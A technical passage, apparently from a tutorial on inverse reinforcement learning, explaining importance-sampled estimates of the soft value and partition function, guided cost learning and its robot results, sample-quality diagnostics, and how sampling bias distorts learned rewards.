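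Lowering the temperature also increases the number of samples required. In the running example, a temperature of α makes the Boltzmann policy a normal distribution with variance α, while a uniform proposal stays the same. Each tenfold fall in α adds 1.15 nats per dimension to the policy's KL divergence from the proposal. In ten dimensions, that multiplies the required number of samples by 100,000, from 6,900 at α = 1 to about 700 million at α = 0.1. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version of their law for estimating the partition function at one temperature from samples drawn at another. Uniform sampling is the limit as the sampling temperature goes to infinity.

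For trajectories, the mismatch accumulates over time. The transition probabilities are the same under the target and the proposal, so they cancel, and the trajectory's log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of its actions. Suppose the proposal is off by 0.1 nats per step, as when the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian action is wrong by 0.45 standard deviations. Over 100 steps, L reaches 10, and the estimate needs about exp(10) ≈ 22,000 trajectories. Under the variance criterion, it would need exp(20), or 485 million. At a single state, the same mismatch gives exp(0.1) ≈ 1.1, so a few actions are enough. This is a strong reason to estimate V(s) state by state, although doing so requires a Q-function that already includes the soft values of later states.

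### Practical proposals

A uniform distribution over the allowed actions is the simplest choice. Its density is a known constant, it covers every region, and it needs no training that could fail. It is often enough in one or two dimensions with a moderate temperature. Haarnoja and colleagues note that it can scale poorly to high dimensions, and the temperature calculation above shows how quickly it becomes unusable as the Boltzmann policy sharpens.

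Another option is to sample actions from a Gaussian fitted to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) points out that the best sampling distribution under the true reward is the one that produced the demonstrations. The maximum-likelihood fit also minimises the KL divergence in the direction that matters, from the demonstrations to the Gaussian. But early in training, the learned reward may favour quite different actions. Demonstrations in continuous state spaces also usually contain only one action per visited state, so a proposal for any other state has to generalise from nearby visited states.

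Finn, Levine and Abbeel compared their method with earlier ones that keep the proposal fixed. The simulated tasks were navigating around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm and inserting a peg with a seven-joint arm. The earlier methods drew their samples from either a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations. Adding more of these samples generally did not improve performance, which they attribute to all the samples coming from the same distribution. This is unsurprising under the exp(L) law, since ten times as many samples make up for only 2.3 nats of mismatch.

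Sampling actions from the current policy can keep the proposal close to the Boltzmann policy as the reward changes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)*, Shkurti gives this as the reason for using an adaptive proposal. Guided cost learning adapts its proposal by alternately improving a policy and a reward.

Policy training, however, minimises the KL divergence in the wrong order for this purpose. Maximising expected Q plus entropy brings the divergence from the policy to the Boltzmann policy down, and that divergence does not penalise missing a region very much. Consider a one-dimensional problem with two equal peaks:

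exp(Q(a)) = exp(−(a − 5)²/2) + exp(−(a + 5)²/2), with α = 1.

Here Z = 2√(2π) and V = 1.612. A Gaussian policy that has settled on the right-hand peak, N(5,1), has a divergence of only log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the Boltzmann policy. The divergence in the other order, L, is 24.3. Even exp(24.3) samples would be far too few, because the log ratio is not concentrated. It is about −0.7 for half the target's probability mass and about 49 for the other half. The missed peak alone has a divergence of 50 nats to the proposal, so reaching it would take on the order of exp(50) ≈ 5 × 10²¹ samples. The single Gaussian that minimises L has mean 0 and variance 26, which covers both peaks and gives L = 0.94.

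A sampling policy can also be too narrow even if it covers every peak. If the Boltzmann policy is Gaussian, a Gaussian sampling policy whose standard deviation is less than 71% of the correct one in any direction gives importance weights with infinite variance. A sampling policy twice as wide as the Boltzmann policy raises the average squared weight by a factor of only 1.51 per dimension, so a wider policy is safer when the right width is uncertain.

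### Mixing several proposals

Sampling from several distributions protects against the failure of any one of them, provided that the weights use the combined density. With n_k samples from proposal q_k and M samples in total, the estimate is

Ẑ = (1/M) Σ exp(Q(s,a_i)/α) / q_mix(a_i|s), with q_mix = Σ_k (n_k/M) q_k.

This is multiple importance sampling. *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye et al., 2017) derives it for maximum-entropy reward learning and shows that Ẑ is unbiased. In the proof, the probability density of action a, averaged over all the samples, is q_mix(a|s), which cancels the denominator and leaves the integral of exp(Q/α). Each sample's weight depends on every component's density, including components that did not produce it.

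If q_mix mixes two proposals equally, its density is at least half that of either one. The average squared weight is therefore at most twice that of the better proposal, and L increases by at most log 2. For example, in one dimension, mixing the narrow normal with variance 0.4 and the broad one with standard deviation 2 gives an average squared weight of at most 3.02, while the narrow proposal alone gives infinity. Dividing each sample's exp(Q/α) by the density of the proposal it came from would also give an unbiased estimate, but its variance would still be infinite.

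A small broad component can also fix the two-peak example. If one action in ten comes from a uniform distribution on [−10,10] and the rest from N(5,1), the average squared weight is about 14, compared with on the order of exp(100) without the uniform component. This works well in one dimension, but in seven the uniform samples would rarely land near the missed peak, so a component already concentrated near that peak would be much more useful.

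Finn, Christiano and colleagues recommend an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples. The learned reward tends to be high on the demonstrations, so a policy that misses them would produce a very noisy estimate. Computing the importance weights requires the density of the demonstrations, which is unknown. Finn, Levine and Abbeel fit a single Gaussian over trajectories and found it accurate enough for the weights. Finn, Christiano and colleagues also consider using the learned model's own density, which requires estimating the unknown normalizing constant Z along with the reward.

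An incorrect density causes an error that more samples cannot remove. In the running example, suppose all the samples are demonstrations from the standard normal, but the fitted density has standard deviation 2. The average weight then converges to 1.51Z, and V̂ ends up 0.41 too high. Policy samples with a known density reduce this error, which is another reason to combine them with demonstrations.

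Some implementations drop the importance weights. Yang and colleagues derived the unbiased estimator but set the weights to one for numerical stability in their experiment, which learned a reward from the topics that 406 Twitter users posted about. They report that the reward learning succeeded. But the unweighted average of exp(Q/α) estimates ∫ q exp(Q/α) da instead of ∫ exp(Q/α) da. With the proposal N(1,1) in the running example, the logarithm of the first integral is −0.60, while the true V is 0.919. The unweighted estimate of the average action converges to 0.5 instead of 0. In a toy problem with a known answer, Finn, Levine and Abbeel found that importance weights were necessary to recover the true distribution. Subtracting the largest log weight prevents overflow without introducing this error, so it is worth trying first.

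### Effective sample size

The cheapest check uses only the weights already computed. The effective sample size is

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals M when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. The four actions sampled earlier in the running example had relative weights of 1, 0.407, 0.223 and 0.091, which give an ESS of 2.4. For large M, ESS/M approaches one divided by the average squared normalised weight. In ten dimensions, the broad normal proposal yields one effective sample per 62 draws, and the uniform proposal yields one per 32,000.

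When the weights may have infinite variance, Sanz-Alonso suggests replacing the formula with one based on KL divergence. This amounts to scaling the weights to sum to one and taking the exponential of their entropy, which gives 2.9 for the same four actions.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. As an example threshold, they accept the estimate if this average is below 0.01. They tried the check on random paths across a 10 × 10 grid, a problem Donald Knuth had studied with importance sampling. The average was above 0.2 with 1,000 paths and tiny with 100,000. The largest of M weights is at least 1/M of the total, so with 50 actions the share is at least 0.02 even if the proposal is perfect, and the threshold has to be looser.

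The ESS can be high even when the samples miss an entire peak, though a low ESS reliably indicates a problem. In the two-peak problem with the proposal N(5,1), the weight of an action is √(2π)(1 + exp(−10a)). Nearly every sampled action lies between 2 and 8, where the second term is negligible, so the weights are all about 2.507. The ESS is then M, the largest share is 1/M, and the jackknife correction is zero. But V̂ is 0.919 when V is 1.612, an error of log 2, because the samples miss the second peak. Only about one draw in 3.5 million falls below zero, where that peak lies.

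Chatterjee and Diaconis give a discrete example of this failure for their own check. The proposal is uniform over N options, and the target puts about half its probability on one of them. Until the sample includes that option, all the weights are equal. They also prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the variance estimated from the sample very probably falls below the tolerance, and that this size does not depend on the target or the proposal. The size in the proof is enormous, but the problem also appears in ordinary use. In their binomial example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples and was misleading about the actual error. They do not prove an equivalent result for self-normalised measures such as ESS, but the two-peak problem shows that ESS can fail.

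### Doubling the sample and integrating numerically

The next check is to double M and see whether V̂ rises. Since the bias is roughly proportional to 1/M, the average rise from M to 2M should equal the bias that remains at 2M. The rise needs to be averaged over many states or repeated draws, because it is usually smaller than the noise in a single estimate.

If the weights are very uneven, the rise in the average estimate from doubling the number of samples, M, understates the remaining bias. In the running example, going from one sample to two with the proposal N(2,1) raises the average estimate by 0.64 and leaves a bias of 1.36. With N(1,1), the rise is 0.21 and the remaining bias is 0.29. The rise is likely to be a better guide to the remaining bias once successive rises have begun to halve. Doubling M does not reveal the missed peak, because 1,000 and 2,000 samples give the same wrong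 estimate.

With one or two action dimensions, numerical integration can show whether a sampled estimate of V is accurate. In the two-peak problem, evaluating Q at the 31 whole numbers from −15 to 15, summing exp(Q) and taking the logarithm gives V correct to at least seven decimal places. A neural network's Q may have sharper features, so the grid should be refined until the answer stops changing. A 200 × 200 grid in two dimensions takes 40,000 evaluations per state, which is too slow for every training update but practical for a few dozen test states. For larger action spaces, running the same test on a simplified task with one or two free action coordinates can expose errors in the code, such as a missing density correction.

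### Bracketing the soft value

In higher dimensions, it is possible to trap V between two averages of the single-sample estimate, Q − α log q. Its average over the proposal is V − α KL(q‖π), the lower bound already derived for M = 1. Over the Boltzmann policy π, where Q = V + α log π, the average is

E_π[Q − α log q] = V + α KL(π‖q).

KL(q‖π) averages over q, and KL(π‖q) averages over π. Neither divergence can be negative, so samples from q give a lower bound on the soft value and samples from the Boltzmann policy π give an upper bound. Haarnoja and colleagues use the identity behind the lower bound to prove that soft policy updates never make a policy worse.

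In the running example with the proposal N(1,1), Q − log q equals 1.419 − a. Its average is 0.419 over the proposal, where a has mean 1, and 1.419 over the Boltzmann policy, where a has mean 0. The true soft value, 0.919, lies between these two averages.

More samples narrow the bracket. The lower end becomes the ordinary plug-in estimate with M actions. The upper end applies the same formula to one action drawn from the Boltzmann policy and M − 1 drawn from the proposal. Each possible batch is Ẑ/Z times as likely under this procedure as under sampling only from the proposal, so the average of log Ẑ is E_q[(Ẑ/Z) log Ẑ]. This is at least log Z because x log x is convex. With M = 2, the bracket in the running example shrinks to about 0.63 to 1.22.

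The upper end requires samples from the Boltzmann policy but not their densities under it, so a Markov chain can supply the samples. In the two-peak problem, correct samples would put the single-sample upper end at 25.9 and the lower end at 0.919, a gap too large to miss. But a chain that starts from the proposal's own samples will almost never cross from one peak to the other. Both ends then come out at 0.919, so they agree on the wrong value. Blumenthal and colleagues list separated modes as a sampling difficulty distinct from high dimension. One remedy they describe is annealed importance sampling, which moves samples through a series of intermediate distributions and corrects the result with weights. Starting several chains at widely scattered actions is a precaution that takes less computation.

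In reward learning, the demonstrations provide additional starting points that do not depend on the proposal. Even without running a chain, we can compare the log weight of each demonstrated action with those of the sampled actions. In the two-peak problem, a demonstration at a = −5 has a log weight of 50.9, while every sampled action has 0.919. This gap shows that the proposal has missed something, even if the demonstration is not an exact draw from the Boltzmann policy. The comparison cannot reveal a peak that the demonstrations also miss. Such a peak can easily arise when a flexible reward network assigns high values to actions that no expert has tried.

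## Guided cost learning as a worked procedure

Guided cost learning, the method of Finn, Levine and Abbeel, made sampled partition functions work on real robots. It trains a neural-network reward and a controller together and estimates the partition function from the controller's trajectories, so the proposal distribution changes with the reward, whereas most earlier sampling methods kept it fixed.

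### Fixed proposals

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy. Among trajectory distributions whose average features match the expert's to within a tolerance, they look for the one closest to the baseline's in KL divergence. The solution multiplies the baseline's density by exp(θ·f(τ)), where f(τ) is the vector of total features along the trajectory and θ holds the reward weights. To estimate the model average in the reward gradient, they run any convenient sampling policy π and give each trajectory the weight

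w(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) · U(τ)/π(τ).

U(τ) is the product of the action probabilities under the baseline, and π(τ) is the same product under the sampling policy. The transition probabilities cancel, so the learner needs no model of the environment.

Sampling actions uniformly at random was enough in small problems. In a 50 × 50 gridworld, ten random trajectories gave a reward similar to the true one. The hardest test was ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Boularias and colleagues learned a reward from ten recorded human motions and 1,000 sampled trajectories. With this reward, policy search learned to catch the ball every time. The search started from other human recordings that they had altered slightly to make the ball miss the cup, so the reward only had to be accurate near human movements.

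Path integral inverse reinforcement learning instead samples near the demonstrations, and assumes only that each demonstration is better than nearby trajectories. Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues applied it to grasping and other manipulation tasks in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013). Sampling this way keeps the proposal close to good behaviour in high-dimensional spaces, but *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) argues that such samples may not include informative and varied examples of bad behaviour.

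*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2011), a precursor to guided cost learning, began to adapt its samples to the learned reward. It drew 50 trajectories around one demonstration of a simulated point mass, then in each round added the trajectory that was optimal under the current reward. The learned reward improved over the rounds. However, the added trajectories were not drawn from a distribution with a known density, and the method used no importance weights.

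### The outer loop

Finn and colleagues work with costs, which are negative rewards. With R_θ(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory and a temperature of 1, they maximise

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ R_θ(τ_i) − log [ (1/M) Σ exp(R_θ(τ_j)) / q(τ_j) ].

The first sum runs over N demonstrations. The second runs over M sampled trajectories, and the logarithm is the plug-in estimate of the log partition function over trajectories. The outer loop has six steps:

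1. Start with a controller that either explores at random or roughly tracks the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller and record a few trajectories (five per round in the simulated experiments).
3. Add them to a pool of all the trajectories sampled so far.
4. Update the reward, using the pool and the demonstrations.
5. Improve the controller under the new reward, using the latest trajectories and limiting how far it can move.
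6. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep both the reward and the controller.

Guided cost learning improves the controller by only one limited step between reward updates. The trajectories used for that step are also used to estimate the partition function, so the reward update needs no extra robot time. Rawat and Rust call this lazy policy optimisation and count it as one of the method's three innovations, along with neural-network rewards and importance sampling. However, Boularias and colleagues had used importance sampling five years earlier.

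### Updating the reward

Step 4 is itself a loop of many small updates:

1. Draw a random batch of demonstrations.
2. Draw a random batch of trajectories from the pool.
3. Add the demonstrations to the pool batch.
4. Estimate the reward gradient from the two batches.
5. Move θ along the gradient.

The gradient estimate is

∇L ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇R_θ(τ_i) − Σ w_j ∇R_θ(τ_j) / Σ w_j,

where N is now the number of demonstrations in the batch and w_j is the importance weight of a trajectory in the enlarged pool batch. Backpropagation needs just one coefficient per trajectory, 1/N in the demonstration sum and −w_j/Σw in the other. A demonstration appears in both sums. Finn and colleagues found this necessary with small batches, because otherwise the objective can improve without limit, and in practice it often did.

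The logarithm of a sum does not split into one term per trajectory, so a small batch gives a biased estimate of the gradient for the whole pool. "Guided Cost Learning" reports that training on batches worked anyway.

The one-step problem with r_θ(a) = −θa²/2 illustrates the effect of the weights. Suppose the expert's actions have a mean square of 1, so the correct θ is 1. The learner starts at θ = 0.25 with the controller N(0,4), which is the Boltzmann policy for that reward. The controller produces the actions −3, −1, 0.5 and 2. We leave the demonstrations out of the pool batch to keep the arithmetic short. The four weights are equal, the mean square of the actions is 3.56, and the gradient is 3.56/2 − 1/2 = 1.28.

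A step of about 0.2 times the gradient raises θ to 0.5. The same four actions now have relative weights of 0.32, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.61. Their weighted mean square is 2.33, which gives a gradient of 0.66; the exact value is 0.5. If the learner had kept the weights equal, the gradient would have stayed at 1.28 and θ would have risen past 1. Reweighting lets the learner take several reward steps before it has to run the robot again.

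### Improving the controller

The controller chooses each action from a Gaussian whose mean is a linear function of the state, with separate coefficients for every time step. Step 5 of the outer loop looks for the controller q that maximises

E_q[R_θ(τ)] + H(q), subject to KL(q‖q_old) ≤ ε.

H(q) is the entropy of the trajectory distribution. If it were omitted, the best controller for the one-step example would always choose a = 0, so all later samples would be identical. With the entropy term and no KL limit, the best distribution is proportional to exp(R_θ(τ)), which is the ideal proposal for estimating the partition function.

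The limit ε slows this movement. In the example, the Boltzmann policy for θ = 0.5 has variance 2, but with a limit of 0.05 nats, the controller's variance can fall only from 4 to 2.47.

The limit is needed because the algorithm doesn't know the robot's dynamics. For each time step, it fits a linear model to the latest trajectories. It then computes a new controller with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. The linear model is accurate only near the trajectories used to fit it, so a controller that moved too far from them would reach states where the model is wrong. Small steps also keep the controller from overfitting to a poor early reward.

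Five trajectories give only five data points per time step, far too few for the peg-insertion task, which has 26 state coordinates and 7 torques. To compensate, the algorithm uses a mixture of Gaussians, fitted to the transitions from all rounds, as a prior. It also adapts ε by comparing the predicted improvement with the actual one. Since the reward changes between rounds, Finn and colleagues measure both improvements with the preceding reward.

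### Densities and dynamics in the weights

After k rounds, the pool holds trajectories from k controllers, so the weights use a combined density, here the plain average of the k controllers' densities. The plain average is correct when each controller has contributed the same number of trajectories. Each new controller changes the denominator in every old trajectory's weight, so the learner must recompute those weights.

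Finn and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to the demonstrations in the pool and use it to estimate their density. A 100-step peg insertion involves 700 torques, and 20 demonstrations cannot determine a full covariance matrix of that size, so any such fit relies on simplifying assumptions.

Transition probabilities cancel from the weights only if the expert's distribution includes them, a condition that the formula for L(θ) does not show. Boularias and colleagues include them, as does *Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020), a paper on predicting how pedestrians and drivers interact.

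Finn and colleagues instead write the expert's density as exp(R_θ(τ))/Z, with no transition probabilities. This makes no difference if the dynamics are deterministic. If they are random, the transition densities in q do not cancel, so the weights depend on the noise. Suppose independent Gaussian noise disturbs each of 26 state coordinates at each of 100 steps. However small the disturbances are, the noise alone gives the log weights a standard deviation of about 36, and one trajectory will usually dominate the estimate.

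Implementations for noisy systems should therefore compute q from the action densities only. This amounts to putting the transition probabilities back into the expert's distribution. The trajectory model still overstates the probability of favorable random outcomes, and fixing that requires the causal-entropy correction.

### The point-mass test

To check that the procedure recovers a known answer, Finn and colleagues generated 40 demonstrations of a simulated point mass from four known linear-Gaussian distributions. Under each distribution, the mass moved to the origin from a different starting position. They measured the KL divergence between the learned trajectories and the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps.

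The divergence was 230.66 when the weights used the true density of the demonstrations, and using the fitted Gaussian instead raised it by about 18%, to 272.71. The first result is far from an exact match, though Finn and colleagues describe it as very close to the true distribution. It averages 2.3 nats per step, as much as moving the mean of one Gaussian coordinate by 2.1 standard deviations.

Two variants of the algorithm recovered a similar mean but the wrong variance. Dropping the importance weights made the learned distribution much too wide, and dropping the entropy term from the controller's objective gave a variance of zero.

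The one-step Gaussian problem explains the excess width. If the learner leaves out the division by q, it computes the model average under a density proportional to q(a) exp(r_θ(a)). When the controller has variance v, that density has variance 1/(θ + 1/v) instead of 1/θ, and learning stops when this equals the variance m of the demonstrations. The controller also adapts to the reward until v = 1/θ, so θ = 1/(2m) and the controller's variance is 2m, twice the expert's. With a fixed and very broad proposal, 1/v would be close to zero and the error would be small. Leaving out the weights, as the path integral methods did, is therefore more harmful when the proposal adapts to the reward.

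### Results on a robot

The real-world tests used one seven-joint arm of a PR2, a research robot. In the first task, the arm had to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack. A reward Finn and colleagues wrote by hand had produced an aggressive motion that cracked a plate. In the second task, the arm had to pour almonds into a cup it could locate only through camera images. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by guiding the arm by hand.

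"Guided Cost Learning" compares its method with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the better of the two earlier methods in its simulations. The paper extends this baseline to neural-network rewards and draws the baseline's samples from a controller fitted to the demonstrations.

| Task and reward | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning: its own controller | Guided cost learning: new policy trained on its reward |
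|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not reported |

For the dish, success meant an unbroken plate in the correct slot. For pouring, the figure is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, so 84.7% is between 12 and 13 almonds. The neural-network pouring results are averages over two cup positions. (An affine reward replaces the learned features with the raw inputs.)

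In the last column, Finn and colleagues froze the learned reward and trained a policy on it from scratch for new target positions. The drop from 84.7% to 34% means the pouring reward was reliable mainly near the trajectories the controller had already tried. Training does not lower the learned reward in regions that no controller visited, so a new policy can find high reward there for bad behaviour. The dish reward transferred better, and the dish position used for learning lay among the demonstrated ones.

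Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward on hard tasks, since the policy still works. They also found that learning the reward again for each new cup position usually succeeded more often than reusing an old one, probably because the new samples carry information about how the task varies. A policy alone is enough for a robot that has to pour almonds, but not for someone who needs the reward to predict behaviour in new conditions or to learn what the expert values.

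The comparison with relative entropy learning varies more than the estimate of the partition function. Guided cost learning trained its controller while the reward was still adapting to the test position, whereas the relative entropy method had to finish its reward before training a policy on it. The 34% is the fairer figure to compare with 10%, because in both cases a new policy was trained on a frozen reward. Even then, the two methods differ in the source and number of their samples (150 per cup position for the older method, 75 and 130 for the newer one). No robot experiment removed only the importance weights or only the entropy term, so the evidence for those two parts comes from the point-mass task.

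The reward network also needed regularisation, which is separate from sampling. Finn and colleagues penalised rewards that change abruptly along a trajectory, and in simulation the arm never inserted the peg without this penalty. On the robot, both methods used the same penalties, so the penalties do not explain the difference in the methods' results.

### What later work kept and changed

*rePIRL* (2026) applies the procedure to language models to learn rewards for the steps in a chain of reasoning. It still alternates between reward and policy, and it keeps the importance weights and the entropy term. Other work has dropped the partition function. For example, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learns its reward from a discriminator, a classifier that separates expert responses from a model's. This approach is close to the adversarial methods that grew out of guided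 cost learning.

Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to update the reward after every demonstration, for uses such as inferring the goals of a radar while it is tracking a target. The logarithm of a sum gets in the way because it ties all the samples together. They replace the log of the average weight with the average of the log weights plus a constant, which is an upper bound if the rewards and sampling densities are bounded. The sampling densities are fixed during a reward update, so they drop out, leaving a simpler objective to maximise:

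(1/N) Σ R_θ(τ_i) − (1/M) Σ R_θ(τ_j).

The constant is 18.6 when the largest possible weight is exp(20) times the smallest, which is so large that the bound alone is little help in judging whether the likelihood is improving. A better justification is that the gradient of the new objective equals the exact reward gradient whenever the samples come from the model's own distribution. In the one-step Gaussian problem, a fully adapted controller therefore leads to the correct answer, θ = 1/m. While the controller is still adapting, however, the new objective does not correct for the mismatch between the controller's distribution and the model's. The unweighted variant in the point-mass test fails because it drops q but keeps the factor exp(R_θ(τ)).

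The other change is to the update rule. For each demonstration, the algorithm samples one trajectory and takes a Newton step, which uses the second derivatives of the reward to set the size and direction of the update. Ghanem and colleagues compared the algorithm with several other methods on simulated control tasks, giving each a single expert trajectory. A score of 1 means a method matched the expert's reward.

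| Method | CartPole | MountainCar | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.92 | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| Maximum-likelihood method (ML-IRL) | 0.94 | 0.25 | −0.32 | 0.65 |
| Recursive method | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the radar task, the recursive method collected a mean reward of 925, compared with 423 for guided cost learning. The scores are averages over all training episodes, so they depend on how fast a method learns as well as how well it finally behaves. They also vary widely between runs, with standard deviations on HalfCheetah of 0.59 for the recursive method and 1.27 for guided cost learning.

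The gain probably comes more from the update rule than from the new objective. Ghanem and colleagues say that ML-IRL, like their own method, compares average rewards without a log partition function, yet it scored about the same as guided cost learning. Updating after every sample is not enough to produce the gain either. When they ran guided cost learning that way, its score rose to 0.10 on HalfCheetah but fell to 0.84 on CartPole.

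The guided cost learning in these experiments also differs from the 2016 algorithm. Ghanem and colleagues gave every method the same inner controller, which in most tasks plans by simulating hundreds or thousands of action sequences at each step. This makes the comparison between reward updates fairer, but it removes the linear-Gaussian controller and its KL limit and requires a simulator, which the original method was designed to work without.

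Newton steps also take more computation as the reward network grows. The networks in the control tasks had two layers of 16 units. For the 16,000-parameter reward that Finn and colleagues trained for peg insertion, the matrix of second derivatives would have 256 million entries. The recursive method would then need one of the approximations that Ghanem and colleagues leave to future work.

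## How estimation errors change the learned reward

Guided cost learning and related methods return the reward that maximises an estimate of the log-likelihood. This reward can be poor even if V̂ is close to V at the true parameters. How much the error in V̂ harms the learned reward depends on how that error changes as the learner adjusts the reward.

### Errors that change with the reward

Take a problem that ends after one action, so that Q equals r, and write the estimate as V̂ = V + e, where the error e may depend on the reward's parameters θ. The log-likelihood is the average demonstrated reward minus V, all divided by α, so the estimated gradient is

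∇L̂ = ∇L − ∇e/α.

An error in V̂ affects the learned reward only through its slope with respect to θ. Suppose a programmer enters the density of a uniform proposal at half its true value. Every weight doubles and V̂ is too high by α log 2, but the error is the same for every θ, so the learner finds the same reward as before. An error of a few hundredths can do more harm if it changes quickly with θ.

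The slope must be taken with the sampled actions held fixed, because most programs differentiate V̂ that way. This matters when the proposal follows the reward, because the gradient can then be wrong even if the error in V̂ stays constant during training. Let α = 1 and r(a) = −(a − θ)²/2, and suppose the proposal is always N(θ + 1, 1) for the current θ. With 10 samples, the bias formula gives an error of about −0.086 in V̂ for every θ. Because the program treats the samples as fixed, it computes the self-normalised gradient, which is biased toward the proposal's mean by about 0.27. Learning therefore stops about 0.27 short of the correct θ.

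### Why the learner seeks out bad estimates

The plug-in estimate of V is too low on average, and V enters the log-likelihood with a minus sign. The estimated log-likelihood is therefore too high on average, and the learner maximises an upper bound on the true log-likelihood.

In models with hidden variables the sign is reversed, because the likelihood itself is the integral and the plug-in estimate gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Raising a lower bound is fairly safe, since the true value must stay above it. Raising an upper bound, as reward learning does, gives no such assurance, because gradient ascent does not distinguish between rewards that raise the bound by explaining the demonstrations better and rewards that raise it because the samples miss most of the integral.

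### An example with one state

The same quadratic reward, r(a) = −(a − θ)²/2, shows the effect exactly. The unknown θ is the action the expert likes best. The true V is ½ log 2π ≈ 0.919 for every θ, because moving a bell curve sideways does not change the area under it. If the demonstrated actions have mean m, the correct estimate of θ is m.

Now estimate V from M actions a_1, …, a_M drawn from the proposal N(0,1). The weight of each is √(2π) exp(θa_j − θ²/2), and the terms in θ² cancel between the demonstrated reward and V̂. The estimated log-likelihood becomes

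θm − log Σ exp(θa_j) + constant.

The objective's slope in θ is m minus a weighted average of the sampled actions, with weights proportional to exp(θa_j). As θ grows, the weight concentrates on the largest sampled action, and the average approaches that action from below. If m is larger than every sampled action, the slope is positive for every θ and the objective rises without limit as θ increases. If m is smaller than every sampled action, the objective rises without limit as θ decreases. A finite maximum exists only if m lies strictly between the smallest and largest sampled actions.

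Suppose the four samples are −1.3, −0.4, 0.2 and 1.1, and m = 1. The maximum of the estimated log-likelihood is finite but lies at θ ≈ 2.7. Between θ = 1 and θ = 2.7, the estimated log-likelihood rises by 0.27, while the true one falls by 1.42. The difference comes from V̂, which is 0.24 too low at θ = 1 and 1.93 too low at θ = 2.7. If m were 1.2 instead, θ would grow without bound.

The table gives the probability that all M samples fall below m, so that no finite maximum exists.

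| Mean of demonstrations | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 18% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| m = 2 | 79% | 10% | below 0.001% |
| m = 3 | 99% | 87% | 26% |

For m = 2, the KL divergence from the correct Boltzmann policy to the proposal is 2 nats, so by the exp(L) rule, 7 or 8 samples should give a usable estimate of V. Yet even with 100 samples, one reward-learning run in ten has no finite solution. Learning a reward is harder than estimating V for one given reward because the optimiser compares estimates across all values of θ and selects the θ with the best estimated objective.

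Drawing fresh samples at every step reduces the problem but does not remove it. The learner then follows the gradient of the objective averaged over all possible samples. This average has a finite maximum only if m is below the expected largest sample, which is 1.54 for M = 10 and 2.51 for M = 100. With m = 2 and 10 fresh samples per step, θ still drifts upwards indefinitely.

When the samples cover the demonstrations well, the damage is small. For m = 1 and M = 100, adding the leading-order bias to the exact objective gives the condition

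1 − θ + θ exp(θ²)/100 = 0,

whose solution near 1 is θ ≈ 1.03. The learned reward overshoots by 3%, moving away from the proposal. With 10 in place of 100, for M = 10, the equation has no solution at any positive θ. That does not prove that the average objective lacks a maximum (it has one, since 1 is below 1.54), but it does show that the small-bias formula has stopped being useful.

### Adding demonstrations to the samples

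The guided cost learning objective failed in the same way on small batches until Finn and colleagues added demonstrations to the samples. They do not derive the cause, but the one-state example suggests it. Suppose some reward in the family gives the demonstrations a higher average total than the best sampled trajectory, and the learner can multiply that reward by any positive number. Increasing the scale then widens the gap, and the objective grows in proportion.

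A neural network can find such a reward easily. The peg-insertion reward was a quadratic function of 100 learned features, and each round added only five trajectories. Even with 100 fixed features and a linear reward, ruling out such a reward would require the demonstrations' average features to lie inside the region spanned by the samples' features. With 100 or fewer samples, that region has no volume in 100 dimensions, so the average will almost always fall outside it.

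Adding the demonstrations puts a ceiling on the objective. Let the batch hold N demonstrations and M samples, and let z_j be one over the density assigned to trajectory j. The sum Σ z_j exp(R_j) now includes the demonstrations' own terms, so it is at least N times their geometric mean. Taking logarithms shows that the objective cannot exceed

log((M + N)/N) − (1/N) Σ log z_i,

where the sum runs over the demonstrations. Nothing in this ceiling depends on the reward. Raising the reward of the demonstrations now raises the estimated partition function as well.

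An objective with a ceiling may still have no finite maximizer. In the one-state example, if the batch has only one demonstration and it lies to the right of every sample, the objective approaches its ceiling only as θ goes to infinity. The slope shrinks exponentially as θ grows, so training appears to converge. Several different demonstrations prevent this in one dimension, because their mean always lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

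The added demonstrations also change the quantity that the sum estimates, unless the weights take account of where they came from. Suppose a fraction ρ of the points are demonstrations from N(m,1), and the program divides by the proposal density as though all the points had come from N(0,1). With many points, the average weight converges to

Z · (1 − ρ + ρ exp(θm))

instead of Z. This exceeds Z whenever θm is positive, and the excess grows with θ, so it holds the reward back. For m = 1, the learned θ is 0.80 if one point in ten is a demonstration and 0.40 if half of them are. More data does not help. The demonstrations appear on both sides of the objective, and their pull partly cancels.

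Dividing by the density of the mixture, (1 − ρ)N(0,1) + ρN(m,1), restores the correct limit. This is why Finn and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to their demonstrations. The fix requires knowing, at least roughly, the expert's density, which is what the procedure is trying to learn.

### Sampled negatives in a single state

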